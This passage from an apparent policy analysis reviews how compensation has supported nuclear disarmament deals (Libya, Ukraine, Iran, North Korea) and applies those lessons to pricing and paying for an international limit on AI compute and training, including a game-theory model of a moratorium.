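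Sanctions relief is much harder to verify. A government can repeal every order it promised to repeal, and foreign banks may still refuse to handle the other state's money. This happened to Iran after January 2016, because American fines had made banks cautious. France's BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion over dealings with Iran, Sudan and Cuba. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them that legitimate business with Iran was now allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer, a former US Treasury official, answered publicly that the bank had no intention of doing any new business with Iran.

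Washington had lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift, but the governor of Iran's central bank complained in April 2016 that his country had gained almost nothing. He was exaggerating, since Iran's oil exports recovered strongly that year, though Iran did still have problems with banking.

The JCPOA had no independent body to verify sanctions relief. IAEA inspectors certified Iran's nuclear steps, but Iran had to take complaints about the relief to a working group made up of the parties themselves. A future agreement could define payment by what the recipient gets, such as a sum its central bank has spent or a number of barrels it has sold and been paid for. An independent auditor could then confirm the figure before the next batch of uranium is due for dilution. This would make the payer responsible for the decisions of private banks, so it might have to name a bank in advance and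 protect it from prosecution. The recipient would have to open some of its accounts to the auditor, and a state that has spent years evading sanctions may not want outsiders to see how it moves its money.

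## When compensation has worked and when it has not

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed even though inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Good verification is therefore not enough, and researchers have compared cases to find out what else an exchange needs to succeed.

In an early comparison, *The politics of positive incentives in arms control*, Bernauer and Ruloff (1999) asked whether it is sensible to buy cooperation. The book examines Ukraine and North Korea in detail and surveys the incentives in the main multilateral treaties. Its chapter on North Korea is subtitled "a case in progress". The North Korean agreement collapsed within four years, so the two main cases look less alike now than they did in 1999.

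### Rewards and threats in three countries

Reardon compared how two American adversaries, North Korea and Libya, and an ally, South Korea, responded to changes in American policy. He tried to trace each country's decisions through its domestic politics. Rewards won concessions from all three countries. Threats and sanctions worked only in South Korea, and only for a time.

South Korea began preparing to build a bomb in the 1970s, when the American failure in Vietnam made it doubt Washington's protection. It arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. Washington blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promising to keep its forces in the country, according to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008). Reardon finds that the weapons programme then continued in secret and ended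 only in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave security guarantees and political support to Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had recently taken power in a coup.

Reardon concludes that threats delayed the programme and that rewards ended it. But President Park Chung-hee, who had started the programme, was assassinated in 1979, and Reardon considers the change of leader the most important cause of its end. He presents his three cases as a first test of his theory and says the weakest part is the evidence on how the governments reached their decisions.

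### Counting country-years

Three cases are too few to show how often rewards work. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) covers states with active weapons programmes between 1945 and 2012, treating each country in each year as one observation. It records which of ten foreign policies the state faced that year, and whether it expanded or cut back its plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium the year after.

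Cutbacks were rare, following about 5% of the years without a civil nuclear cooperation agreement and over 12% of the years with one. The rate was 6% in years without a defence cooperation agreement and over 13% in years with one. Foreign aid was associated with fewer cutbacks, and Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than simple pay-offs.

This conclusion is probably too strong. Most foreign aid does not depend on the recipient giving up a weapons programme, so the result is weak evidence about payments that do depend on this. Governments may also prefer to sign nuclear and defence agreements with states that already seem willing to cut back.

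The finding on threats is weaker still. States expanded their plants after six of the 26 years in which they faced a military threat (23%), compared with 14% of other years. At the rate for other years, expansion would have followed about four of the 26. The comparison uses only 954 observations, whereas an earlier version of the data, described by Petrovics (2018), had 8,010.

Rupal Mehta is more favourable to threats. Her 2020 book tests the effects of rewards and punishments on all states that engaged in nuclear weapons activity, according to the chapter summaries in ScienceGate's *nuclear reversal*. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that she finds states most likely to give up their programmes when face-saving rewards are combined with sanctions or other punishment. Mehta, Petrovics and Reardon all find that some rewards help, but disagree about whether threats add anything.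 Sanctions alone have a poor record. Uppsala University (2025) puts their success rate at 20–30% and names only Libya and South Africa as states that voluntarily abandoned weapons programmes after major nuclear sanctions. Reardon thinks sanctions contributed little to Libya's decision.

### A common treaty and separate deals

Verdier asks why most states joined the NPT on its standard terms while others received something extra. In his model, the nuclear powers compensate pairs of rival states for restraint, and a state in a more intense rivalry needs more compensation. A treaty offers every member the same terms, so it has to give each of them as much as the member that needs the most. Separate deals give each state only what it needs, but the nuclear powers have to negotiate each one.

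Suppose ten states need payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 10, and negotiating any agreement costs 3. A single treaty that pays every state the same amount would cost 103, and ten separate deals would cost 85. A treaty with the three states that need the least and separate deals with the other seven would cost 82, and no other split between one treaty and separate deals is cheaper. If each state's restraint is worth only 10 to the buyers, they will leave out the three states that need the most, which would cost at least 11 each. Verdier's model produces the same three groups. He puts Sweden in the treaty group, Ukraine and South Korea in the group that gets separate deals, and India, Pakistan and Israel in the group left out. The nuclear powers also impose sanctions on the states they leave out.

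Verdier tested this by measuring how quickly countries ratified the NPT. In the largest of four versions of the test, which covered 157 countries, a long-running rivalry lowered the rate of ratification by 41%, while a defence guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71%, though members of the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American states, ratified more slowly. A substantial increase in American aid per person raised the rate by only 4%, and this effect appeared only when Verdier left out a measure of democracy.

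Protection therefore seems to have mattered much more than money. However, many of the guarantees, including NATO's, were older than the treaty, so some allies may have joined without compensation because they already felt safe.

### What Libya gave up

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but assembled only a few simpler ones, and was probably years away from a bomb. It also had about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs.

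Nearly all the nuclear equipment left Libya within three months. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out the bomb design and about 25 tonnes of equipment, and in March a ship collected most of the rest, along with Libya's Scud-C missiles. Libyan workers crushed the empty bombs with bulldozers. The mustard agent took longer because Libya had to destroy it on site, and a little under half remained in early 2011. Later that year, Libya's new government declared a small stock of filled chemical shells that Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler since 1969, had hidden from inspectors.

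The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004 and allowed most trade and investment in April. In September it released more than $1 billion of frozen Libyan assets. It restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, two and a half years after the announcement.

Libya paid more cash than it received. In August 2003 it agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, or $2.7 billion in all. The instalments depended on the end of UN and American sanctions and Libya's removal from the terrorism list. In return for giving up its weapons programmes and making these payments, Libya regained access to American oil companies and markets, and Washington stopped seeking Gaddafi's overthrow.

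Some Libyan leaders thought they had been underpaid. Starting in November 2009, the government refused for about a month to let a Russian aircraft collect Libya's last highly enriched reactor fuel. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to American diplomats that Libya had not received the compensation it expected. The fuel left in December, after which Libya had almost nothing more to withhold.

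The Bush administration said the invasion of Iraq had helped persuade Gaddafi to give up his weapons programmes. Reardon disagrees and describes years of small exchanges that began with American and British concessions over the Lockerbie trial. He argues that Libya was willing to bargain over its nuclear programme before sanctions had their sharpest effect. In secret talks in 1999, Libya offered to give up its chemical weapons, which supports his argument.

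But Reardon goes too far when he says there is no evidence for the Iraq explanation. Libya approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion. It first admitted American and British experts in October, soon after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. The earlier exchanges probably made a deal possible, and fear of attack and the discovery of the shipment may have sped it up.

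### What other states learned in 2011

In February 2011 many Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces advanced on rebel-held Benghazi. The UN Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians on 17 March. American, British and French forces attacked two days later, and NATO then took command. Its air campaign helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi on 20 October. The United States and Britain had helped overthrow the government with which they had negotiated the 2003 deal.

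If Reardon is right that American acceptance of Gaddafi's rule was the most important concession, Libya lost the main part of its compensation after about seven years. Högklint (2025) argues that, from Ukraine in 1994 to the strikes on Iran in 2025, governments have rewarded states that build weapons and endangered those that comply. According to the HCSS summary, the causes include a lack of credible security guarantees and policies that change from one administration to the next.

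North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi that month for handing over his equipment. These statements are weak evidence of what the two governments learned from Libya, because a state that says it cannot trust the other side also gives itself a reason to demand more compensation.

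Gaddafi's fall in 2011, after he had given up his nuclear programme, does not fully explain how North Korea and Iran behaved. North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so his fall cannot explain its decision to build them. Iran agreed to limit its programme in 2015, four years after his death. Gaddafi probably would not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had refused the deal, since his engineers had struggled with the equipment and his main supplier's network had collapsed. The foreign governments that attacked Libya did so because of the uprising, and they had never promised to protect him from his own people.

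Gaddafi's fall in 2011 gave states a good reason to ask for different terms when giving up strategic assets. Iran kept its engineers and many of its centrifuges in 2015, though it might have insisted on this anyway. When the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials reacted angrily and threatened to cancel a summit with President Trump. Kim Jong Un still met Trump, but did not hand over any weapons. Gaddafi's fall has not stopped states from negotiating, but it has probably made them less willing to surrender everything at the start.

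### Five conditions

The table compares eight cases against five conditions that might explain why some exchanges last. Many of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Asset has low military use to holder | Payer needs continued compliance | Payment survives change of government | Surrender can be checked | Main fear addressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Lasted until 1936 |
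| Israel, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| South Africa, 1991 | Yes | No payment | No payment | Mostly | Yes, beforehand | Lasted |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Yes | No | Fuel yes, assurances no | Yes | No | Warheads gone, Russia later invaded |
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted |
| North Korea, 1994 | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Collapsed in 2002 |
| Libya, 2003 | Yes | Hardly | Until 2011 | Mostly | Partly | Programme gone, government overthrown |
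| Iran, 2015 | No | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Collapsed from 2018 |

All four states whose assets had little military use gave them up for good. Japan and Israel show that a state will also give up an asset it values militarily, but their agreements fully or mostly met the other four conditions. In the two deals that collapsed, the compensation ended after a change of government, and the state giving up the asset still feared attack.

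A state that needs the other side's continued compliance should have a reason to keep providing compensation, but this did not prevent the deals with North Korea and Iran from failing. In both cases a new American government decided that the old terms were not worth keeping. Kazakhstan did well even though the United States did not need its continued compliance, because the United States could finish compensating it within a few years. That need probably matters most when the state giving up the asset wants a lasting commitment in return, such as respect for its borders.

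Whether compensation worked also depends on whose interests we consider. The states that compensated Ukraine and Libya got what they wanted, but both countries were later attacked by governments that had signed or negotiated the deals. A state offering compensation could conclude from these cases that it need not address the other side's main fear, but the same cases may make other states less willing to accept such deals.

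Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The North Korean and Iranian cases failed the conditions on both changes of government and fear of attack, so we cannot tell which mattered more. The conditions also come from these same eight cases, so they would need to fit new ones before anyone could rely on them.

The cases are not a random sample either. Reardon points out that allies often settle nuclear disputes quietly, as South Korea did, so researchers concentrate on difficult adversaries and may become too pessimistic. Fearon's argument about enforcement suggests that they may instead become too optimistic, because states seldom negotiate seriously over deals they expect to fail. Most of the sellers also faced threats or heavy pressure. Kazakhstan is the clearest exception, but it did not want its uranium.

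### Does payment encourage others to build?

If states can sell their weapons programmes, others may start programmes just to sell them. Russia worried about this in 1994, when it hesitated to pay openly for Ukraine's tactical warheads. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences.

Reardon replies that building a programme just to sell it would be a bad investment. If a programme costs $5 billion, can be sold for $8 billion, and carries a 10% chance of provoking an attack that does $20 billion of damage, its expected cost is $7 billion. The state would need to be at least 87.5% sure of finding a buyer to break even. Reardon also finds no sign that North Korea broke an agreement to get better terms. Many more states could have built weapons than have tried, which fits his argument, though he accepts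 that a few cases are not conclusive.

Payment may still affect states that already have a programme. In all three countries Reardon studied, officials came to see the programme as a bargaining chip, whatever their original reasons for starting it. A state that expects an offer may keep its programme longer or, as Benson and Wen's model suggests, leave others unsure whether it has armed. Payment is probably more likely to make existing programmes more expensive to end than to create new ones.

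One way to limit this danger is to offer compensation early. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that the United States should offer allies and partners political, economic and military help before they build uranium enrichment or fuel reprocessing plants. Once a country has these costly facilities, persuading it to trade them away will be hard. He therefore thinks such offers are more promising for Saudi Arabia and Jordan than for Japan or South Korea. Mattiacci and Jones give this argument only partial support. In their statistical model, states with the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons are more likely to pursue and acquire them, but also more likely to abandon their programmes.

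Libya fits Volpe's argument fairly well because much of its equipment was not yet in use. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited their assets, so their cases do not test the argument. Among US partners, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing, but the United States had trouble persuading Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to do the same. Paying early also means paying some states that would never have built anything. If only one of ten states would start a programme, paying all ten 1 each costs 10, while buying out that one state later costs 8. Volpe himself warns of a high risk of moral hazard.

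Compensating a state with non-military goods makes it harder for the state to turn the compensation into weapons. But electricity or food can free up money for the army, and civil nuclear help can spread skills useful for making weapons. Petrovics's figures are mildly reassuring about the second risk, since civil nuclear agreements were associated with more cutbacks and no increase in expansion.

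Buyers can also combine payment with penalties, as Mehta recommends. The type of penalty probably matters. In Benson and Wen's model, a state that expects to be attacked acquires nuclear weapons even if it has little other use for them, because they would help it in the war. The buyer then has more reason to attack.

A penalty that applies to every state outside a treaty, such as losing access to nuclear fuel and technology, is less likely to have this effect. A state can avoid the penalty by joining, and it does not suggest an attack is coming. Verdier finds some evidence that such penalties work. Between 1977 and 1991, the main nuclear suppliers stopped coordinating their export controls, and countries ratified the NPT at about half the rate of other periods. Ratifications rose again in the early 1990s, when the suppliers tightened their rules. But the Cold War ended at almost the same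 time, and Verdier's data cannot separate the two effects.

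## What a state would give up under a limit on AI

Warheads, enriched uranium and air bases are physical things that a government owns and inspectors can count. A limit on artificial intelligence would cover some things of this kind, mainly chips. It would also affect a country's lead in research, which is much harder to measure.

The most far-reaching proposals would stop the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt advanced AI worldwide, and eventually to use them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development. They accept that a halt would delay the benefits of AI.

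### Chips, growth, the lead and secrets

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train AI systems and run them for customers. A limit could require owners to switch off some existing chips, or it could restrict only the production of new ones.

A narrower limit would ban only the largest training runs, which produce the most capable new models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one way to do this, which is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips so that they can still answer users' questions but can't jointly train a large model. The state would keep most of its income from AI but lose the chance to extend its lead in capability.

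Research secrets include training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A state cannot surrender a secret by sharing it, because it keeps its own copy. Sharing methods would reduce the leader's advantage without making anyone safer, and better methods would let a state that cheats do more with fewer chips. Barnett and Scher therefore treat secrets as something to protect during a halt.

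The United States has far more compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research institute's tracking page, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, which would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because little information is public.

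The gap in capability is harder to measure. Comparisons of released models have usually put the best Chinese ones several months behind the best American ones, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that such assessments are imprecise and often wrong. Other measures suggest a wider gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the largest data centre about 27 months ago had the capacity Horinger has now.

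### How AI chips differ from warheads

Ukraine's warheads earned nothing and had to be guarded and serviced, but AI chips earn money every day, so their owners lose income from the moment they switch them off. The owners can also switch the chips back on quickly, which puts the rebuild cost close to zero. In the simplified buyout model used earlier, a rebuild cost that low means the giver needs a yearly payment worth almost as much as the asset.

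Chips also lose value within a few years. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Enriched uranium will be just as useful in ten years, but a promise to keep today's chips switched off will be worth little by then, so a buyer would have to keep adding newer chips to the agreement.

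Most of these chips belong to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. A president can order the air force to give up its missiles, but would need new legal powers, and probably money, to idle Google's data centres.

Finally, the stock of chips is growing fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at this rate and kept doing so, next year's sales would add 1.5 times as much computing power as all the chips sold so far. A state that accepted a one-year ban on new chips would therefore give up more computing power than one that destroyed every existing chip but let sales continue. The ban would also stop an investment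 boom in data centres, hardware and networking, which accounted for 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026.

### The price of an idle year

Published figures can be used to estimate the cost of switching off a one-gigawatt data centre for a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of building one at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives other estimates, ranging from $35 billion by the broker Bernstein to $50–60 billion by Nvidia.

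If the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts fifteen, the data centre loses about $6.9 billion in value each year. The owner also loses rent, which *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts at about $12 billion a year for a gigawatt in ordinary conditions. An idle site uses little electricity, which saves about $0.6 billion at the prices and usage rates in Epoch AI's cost model.

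The owner loses the rent minus the saved electricity, or $11.4 billion. Of this, $6.9 billion is depreciation and $4.5 billion is lost profit, including the return that investors and lenders expect. Adding depreciation to the whole rent would count it twice, because the rent already covers the ageing of the chips. If the chips last three years instead of five, depreciation makes up more of the loss, but the total stays the same.

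The total depends much more on which income counts. Ontiveros and colleagues say that large sites available at short notice rent for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. They also calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by using the same gigawatt to sell access to its AI models. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the models behind these figures, and the highest figures depend on current shortages and prices. The figures are better treated as the most an owner or tenant might claim than as a fair price.

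In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. If 72% of that capacity was in the United States, idling those chips for a year would have cost their American owners about $82 billion at ordinary rents, roughly fifty times what Ukraine received for its nuclear arsenal. The figure would be higher now because there are more chips. But the loss per gigawatt would be smaller if the agreement also stopped the production of new chips. Chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them, so without better ones an owner could earn much of the lost income later.

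These sums measure sale value and leave out what the lead is worth to the state. Suppose the United States idled its data centres for a year while China carried on. The bill would still be $82 billion, but China might use the year to close a gap of several months in capability. If both countries stopped, American owners would lose about as much money, but the United States would keep its lead. A ban on large training runs might cost data-centre owners very little, because their chips could still be used to serve customers, but it might also end the American hope of a decisive advantage.

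### Who would need paying

The United States would give up more computing power than China under almost any limit. If each country idled half its chips, the United States would switch off about seven times as much as China. If both were capped at China's present level, only the United States would have to switch any off.

China would object to the ratio. A freeze at today's levels would leave it permanently behind the United States, as Japan's navy feared when it had to accept three ships for every five American ones in 1922. A Chinese government that expects to catch up in the 2030s would be giving up that prospect, even if it switched off few chips.

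The value of that prospect is uncertain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. If these forecasts are right and American export controls hold, China's share of AI compute will fall, and a freeze now would leave it better off than waiting. But the United States has repeatedly loosened those controls, and Huawei plans a new way of stacking circuits for 2030, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect to do better than the forecasts.

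### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* to ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop racing. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

In the model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that wins safely receives 1. If its rival wins safely, it receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. An uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states C, so C = 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good. The other terms are:

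- Δ is the size of the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe.
- P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).
- R is its higher chance of winning if it races while the other state pauses. It equals P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ.

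If both pause, the frontrunner expects P + (1 − P)(1 − W). If it races against a state that has paused, it expects R[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − R)(1 − W). Pausing is at least as good when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

A larger lead raises P, which lowers the level of C at which the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner is already likely to win, so it gains little by racing and would still face the 15% risk. The follower's condition is the same with P in place of 1 − P, so a larger lead makes that condition harder to meet.

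Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05. The frontrunner then has a 62% chance of winning if both pause and an 88% chance if it races alone. Its expected value is 0.622 from pausing and 0.749 − 0.132C from racing, so it pauses if C is at least 0.96. The follower could raise its chance from 38% to 73% by racing alone, and it pauses only if C is at least 2.22. The table gives the same calculation for other leads.

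| Lead (Δ) | Frontrunner's chance if both pause | C at which frontrunner pauses | C at which follower pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 62% | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| 0.10 | 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.15 | 82% | Any | 3.23 |

These figures assume that the other state pauses. If the follower races, the frontrunner in the main example pauses only when C reaches 6.45. When C is below 2.22, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 2.22 and 6.45, each state pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise, which they call "Trust". Above 6.45, both pause. A larger lead can also produce "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the follower races to overtake it. This happens, for example, when the lead is 0.15 and C is 3.

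More uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing improves a state's chances less. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds in the main example to 0.54 and 0.98. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps. If W falls to 0.7, for instance because the winner shares the benefits, the thresholds are 0.37 and 1.26.

Under a pause in this model, one of the two states still eventually wins, safely, and the frontrunner remains the favourite. The frontrunner gives up the extra speed that comes from taking risks but keeps its lead. It would give up much more under a ban with no end date, so the thresholds are probably too low for the strictest proposals.

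### Adding a payment to the model

Roussel and colleagues do not consider side payments, so the calculations below extend their model and are not part of it. Suppose the frontrunner receives a payment T if it pauses, measured in the same units as a safe win. The level of C at which it pauses then falls by

T/[R(1 − s)].

In the main example, R(1 − s) is 0.132. A payment worth 5% of a safe win lowers the threshold by 0.38, from 0.96 to 0.58. The effect is large because the frontrunner is certain to get the payment, while racing alone carries only a 13% risk of catastrophe.

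If the United States valued a safe win at $10 trillion, a T of 5% would be $500 billion. The $82 billion for a year of idle American chips would lower the threshold by only about 0.06, and most of that money would go towards a cost that the model leaves out.

Paying the frontrunner also doesn't help if the follower is the one unwilling to pause. In the example, the frontrunner would pause at C = 2, but both states race because the follower's threshold is 2.22. If the frontrunner instead pays the follower 0.076, the frontrunner's threshold rises to 1.53 and the follower's falls to the same level, so the two can agree to pause at any C above 1.53.

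The payment goes from the follower to the frontrunner if the frontrunner is the less worried of the two. Suppose the frontrunner's government puts C at 0.5 and the follower's puts it at 5. The frontrunner then needs a payment of about 0.06 to pause. The follower gains by paying this, since it expects 0.32 after the payment and −0.43 from a race. But the model covers only a single choice, so it doesn't show whether either side would keep its promises in later years.

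### Is a shared danger enough?

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because only one could win, a race would raise the risk of war between them, and both would suffer if they lost control of a superintelligence. They also doubt that China is racing now. Roussel and colleagues add that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. If they are right, governments may come to accept a mutual pause without compensation.

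In the model, this view holds only when both governments are afraid enough. If both put C at 5 in the main example, each is willing to pause as long as the other does. Money would add little, but each would need evidence that the other had stopped. The matching limits on American and Soviet missiles rested on a similar shared fear.

But the two governments may not see the same danger. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high W and a low C. Much of the evidence that Roussel and colleagues cite comes from 2023 and 2024 and concerns scientists and the public more than the leaders who would sign an agreement. Beliefs about probability matter too. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 5% instead of 15% would need C to be 1.97 before it paused as frontrunner, about twice as high as before. (The model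 also assumes that a less dangerous race gains a state less speed, which makes racing less attractive. Without that assumption, C would need to be about 4.9.)

Some Americans also think the lead itself makes the country safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down to solve safety problems. On this view, a limit would take away the time the United States needs to be careful, and compensation would have to cover that loss. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes both that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first and that the United States would then choose to use its lead for safety. Both assumptions look doubtful, but an American government that believed them would still demand a lot of compensation.

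Payment is most useful when one government fears a catastrophe much more than the other does, because the worried government has a reason to pay and the other has a reason to accept. If neither is worried, nobody will offer enough. The same condition applies to a buyout of weapons, where the asset must harm the buyer more than it benefits its holder. A shared danger lowers the price, but the two governments could still spend years arguing over the ratio of chips each may keep.

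### Compensating the companies

A payment between governments would not automatically reach the owners of the chips. If China offered the United States trade concessions, shareholders in Google or Amazon might receive nothing. Their own government would decide separately whether to compensate them.

The losses from a limit on AI could fall on a data centre's owner, its tenants or its lenders. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A tenant bears the loss if it has to keep paying rent on chips it is no longer allowed to use, but if it can cancel, the owner loses the rent. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation at 90 days' notice, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Some owners have also borrowed against their data centres, so their lenders could lose money too.

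American law may not settle how much the government owes. The Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes for public use, but courts often let it restrict the use of property without compensating the owner. Congress might still choose to pay in order to reduce opposition. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying that appeals to the idea of an AI race comes from the technology industry.

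The government's choice of what to compensate would affect the payment more than small errors in the estimates. For one idle gigawatt, it could pay $6.9 billion to cover depreciation, $11.4 billion to replace the rent, or closer to $100 billion if it accepted the claims of companies that sell access to models. Paying for depreciation would cover much of the owners' loss on what they have already built, without paying them for profits they had hoped to make. Some companies might gain from a partial limit, since the chips still in use would become scarcer and rent for more.

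Generous terms would also encourage companies to build data centres so they could be paid to leave them idle. An owner paid $11.4 billion a year would recover the $44 billion cost of a new site in less than four years without switching it on. The government could discourage this by compensating only for chips installed before it announced the talks, but companies that expected an announcement would still have reason to build quickly.

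The Chinese government has more control over companies and could probably impose a limit with less compensation. But Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, a site that cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If the government wants companies like Huawei to keep investing in domestic chips after a pause ends, it may also have to cover some of their losses.

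## What could be offered in return for a limit on AI

A government that accepts a limit on AI loses the rent on its companies' chips. It also gives up the services, scientific results and military advantages it hoped to get from better models, and a payer could try to replace some of these. The table lists six kinds of payment, assuming the limit stops states from training more capable models.

| Payment | What the receiver gains | Instalments | Withdrawal | Does it feed the limited capability? |
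|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to buy chips | Computing power of its own | Yes, by yearly quota | Later sales only | Yes, directly |
| Access to existing models | AI services without the cost of training | Yes, by month or by use | Immediate, unless the payer hands over the weights | Partly |
| A share of income from AI | Money | Yes | Later payments only | Only through what the money buys |
| A place in a joint research body | Knowledge and a say in development | Partly | Membership, but not the knowledge | Yes, unless the body works only on safety |
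| Trade concessions outside AI | Cheaper imports, export income or scarce materials | Yes | Within weeks or months | Very little |
| Security assurances | Less fear of attack | Hardly | At any time | No |

Either the United States or China might need compensation, but only the United States could offer chips and access to the strongest models. China would have to offer mostly money, trade and promises.

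### Paying for lost compute with compute

The closest replacement for lost computing power is more computing power. Suppose China agreed not to train models above a certain size, and the United States let it buy chips for its hospitals and factories in return. China could use those chips to train the models it had promised not to. The fuel Russia sent Ukraine in return for its warheads was enriched too little to be used in a bomb, but nobody has found a similar way to make chips that are useful to hospitals and factories and can't be used to train large models.

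Even a small number of chips given as compensation could be enough to break a strict limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models by the number of calculations used to train them, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in about a month, and ten thousand would reach 10²⁵. A state that licensed a hundred thousand chips as compensation would have to know how nearly all of them were being used to verify that the limit was being kept.

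The payer could instead sell chips that are poorly suited to training. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with American export controls, is a partial example. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of the H100, but its memory is about a fifth faster, and memory speed matters a lot when a finished model answers questions. A Chinese hospital running a finished model would lose little by using H20s, while a company training a large model would need about seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Such chips would still be useful for some training, however, because companies now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and much of that work consists of running the model.

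Renting out chips is safer than selling them for the state that offers them. If the United States sold China 100 chips a year and each lasted four years, China would eventually have 400. If the sales then stopped, it would still have 300 after one year and 200 after two, so the punishment for cheating would take effect slowly. A state that rents out chips in its own data centres can cut off the customer the same day and watch for signs of a large training run.

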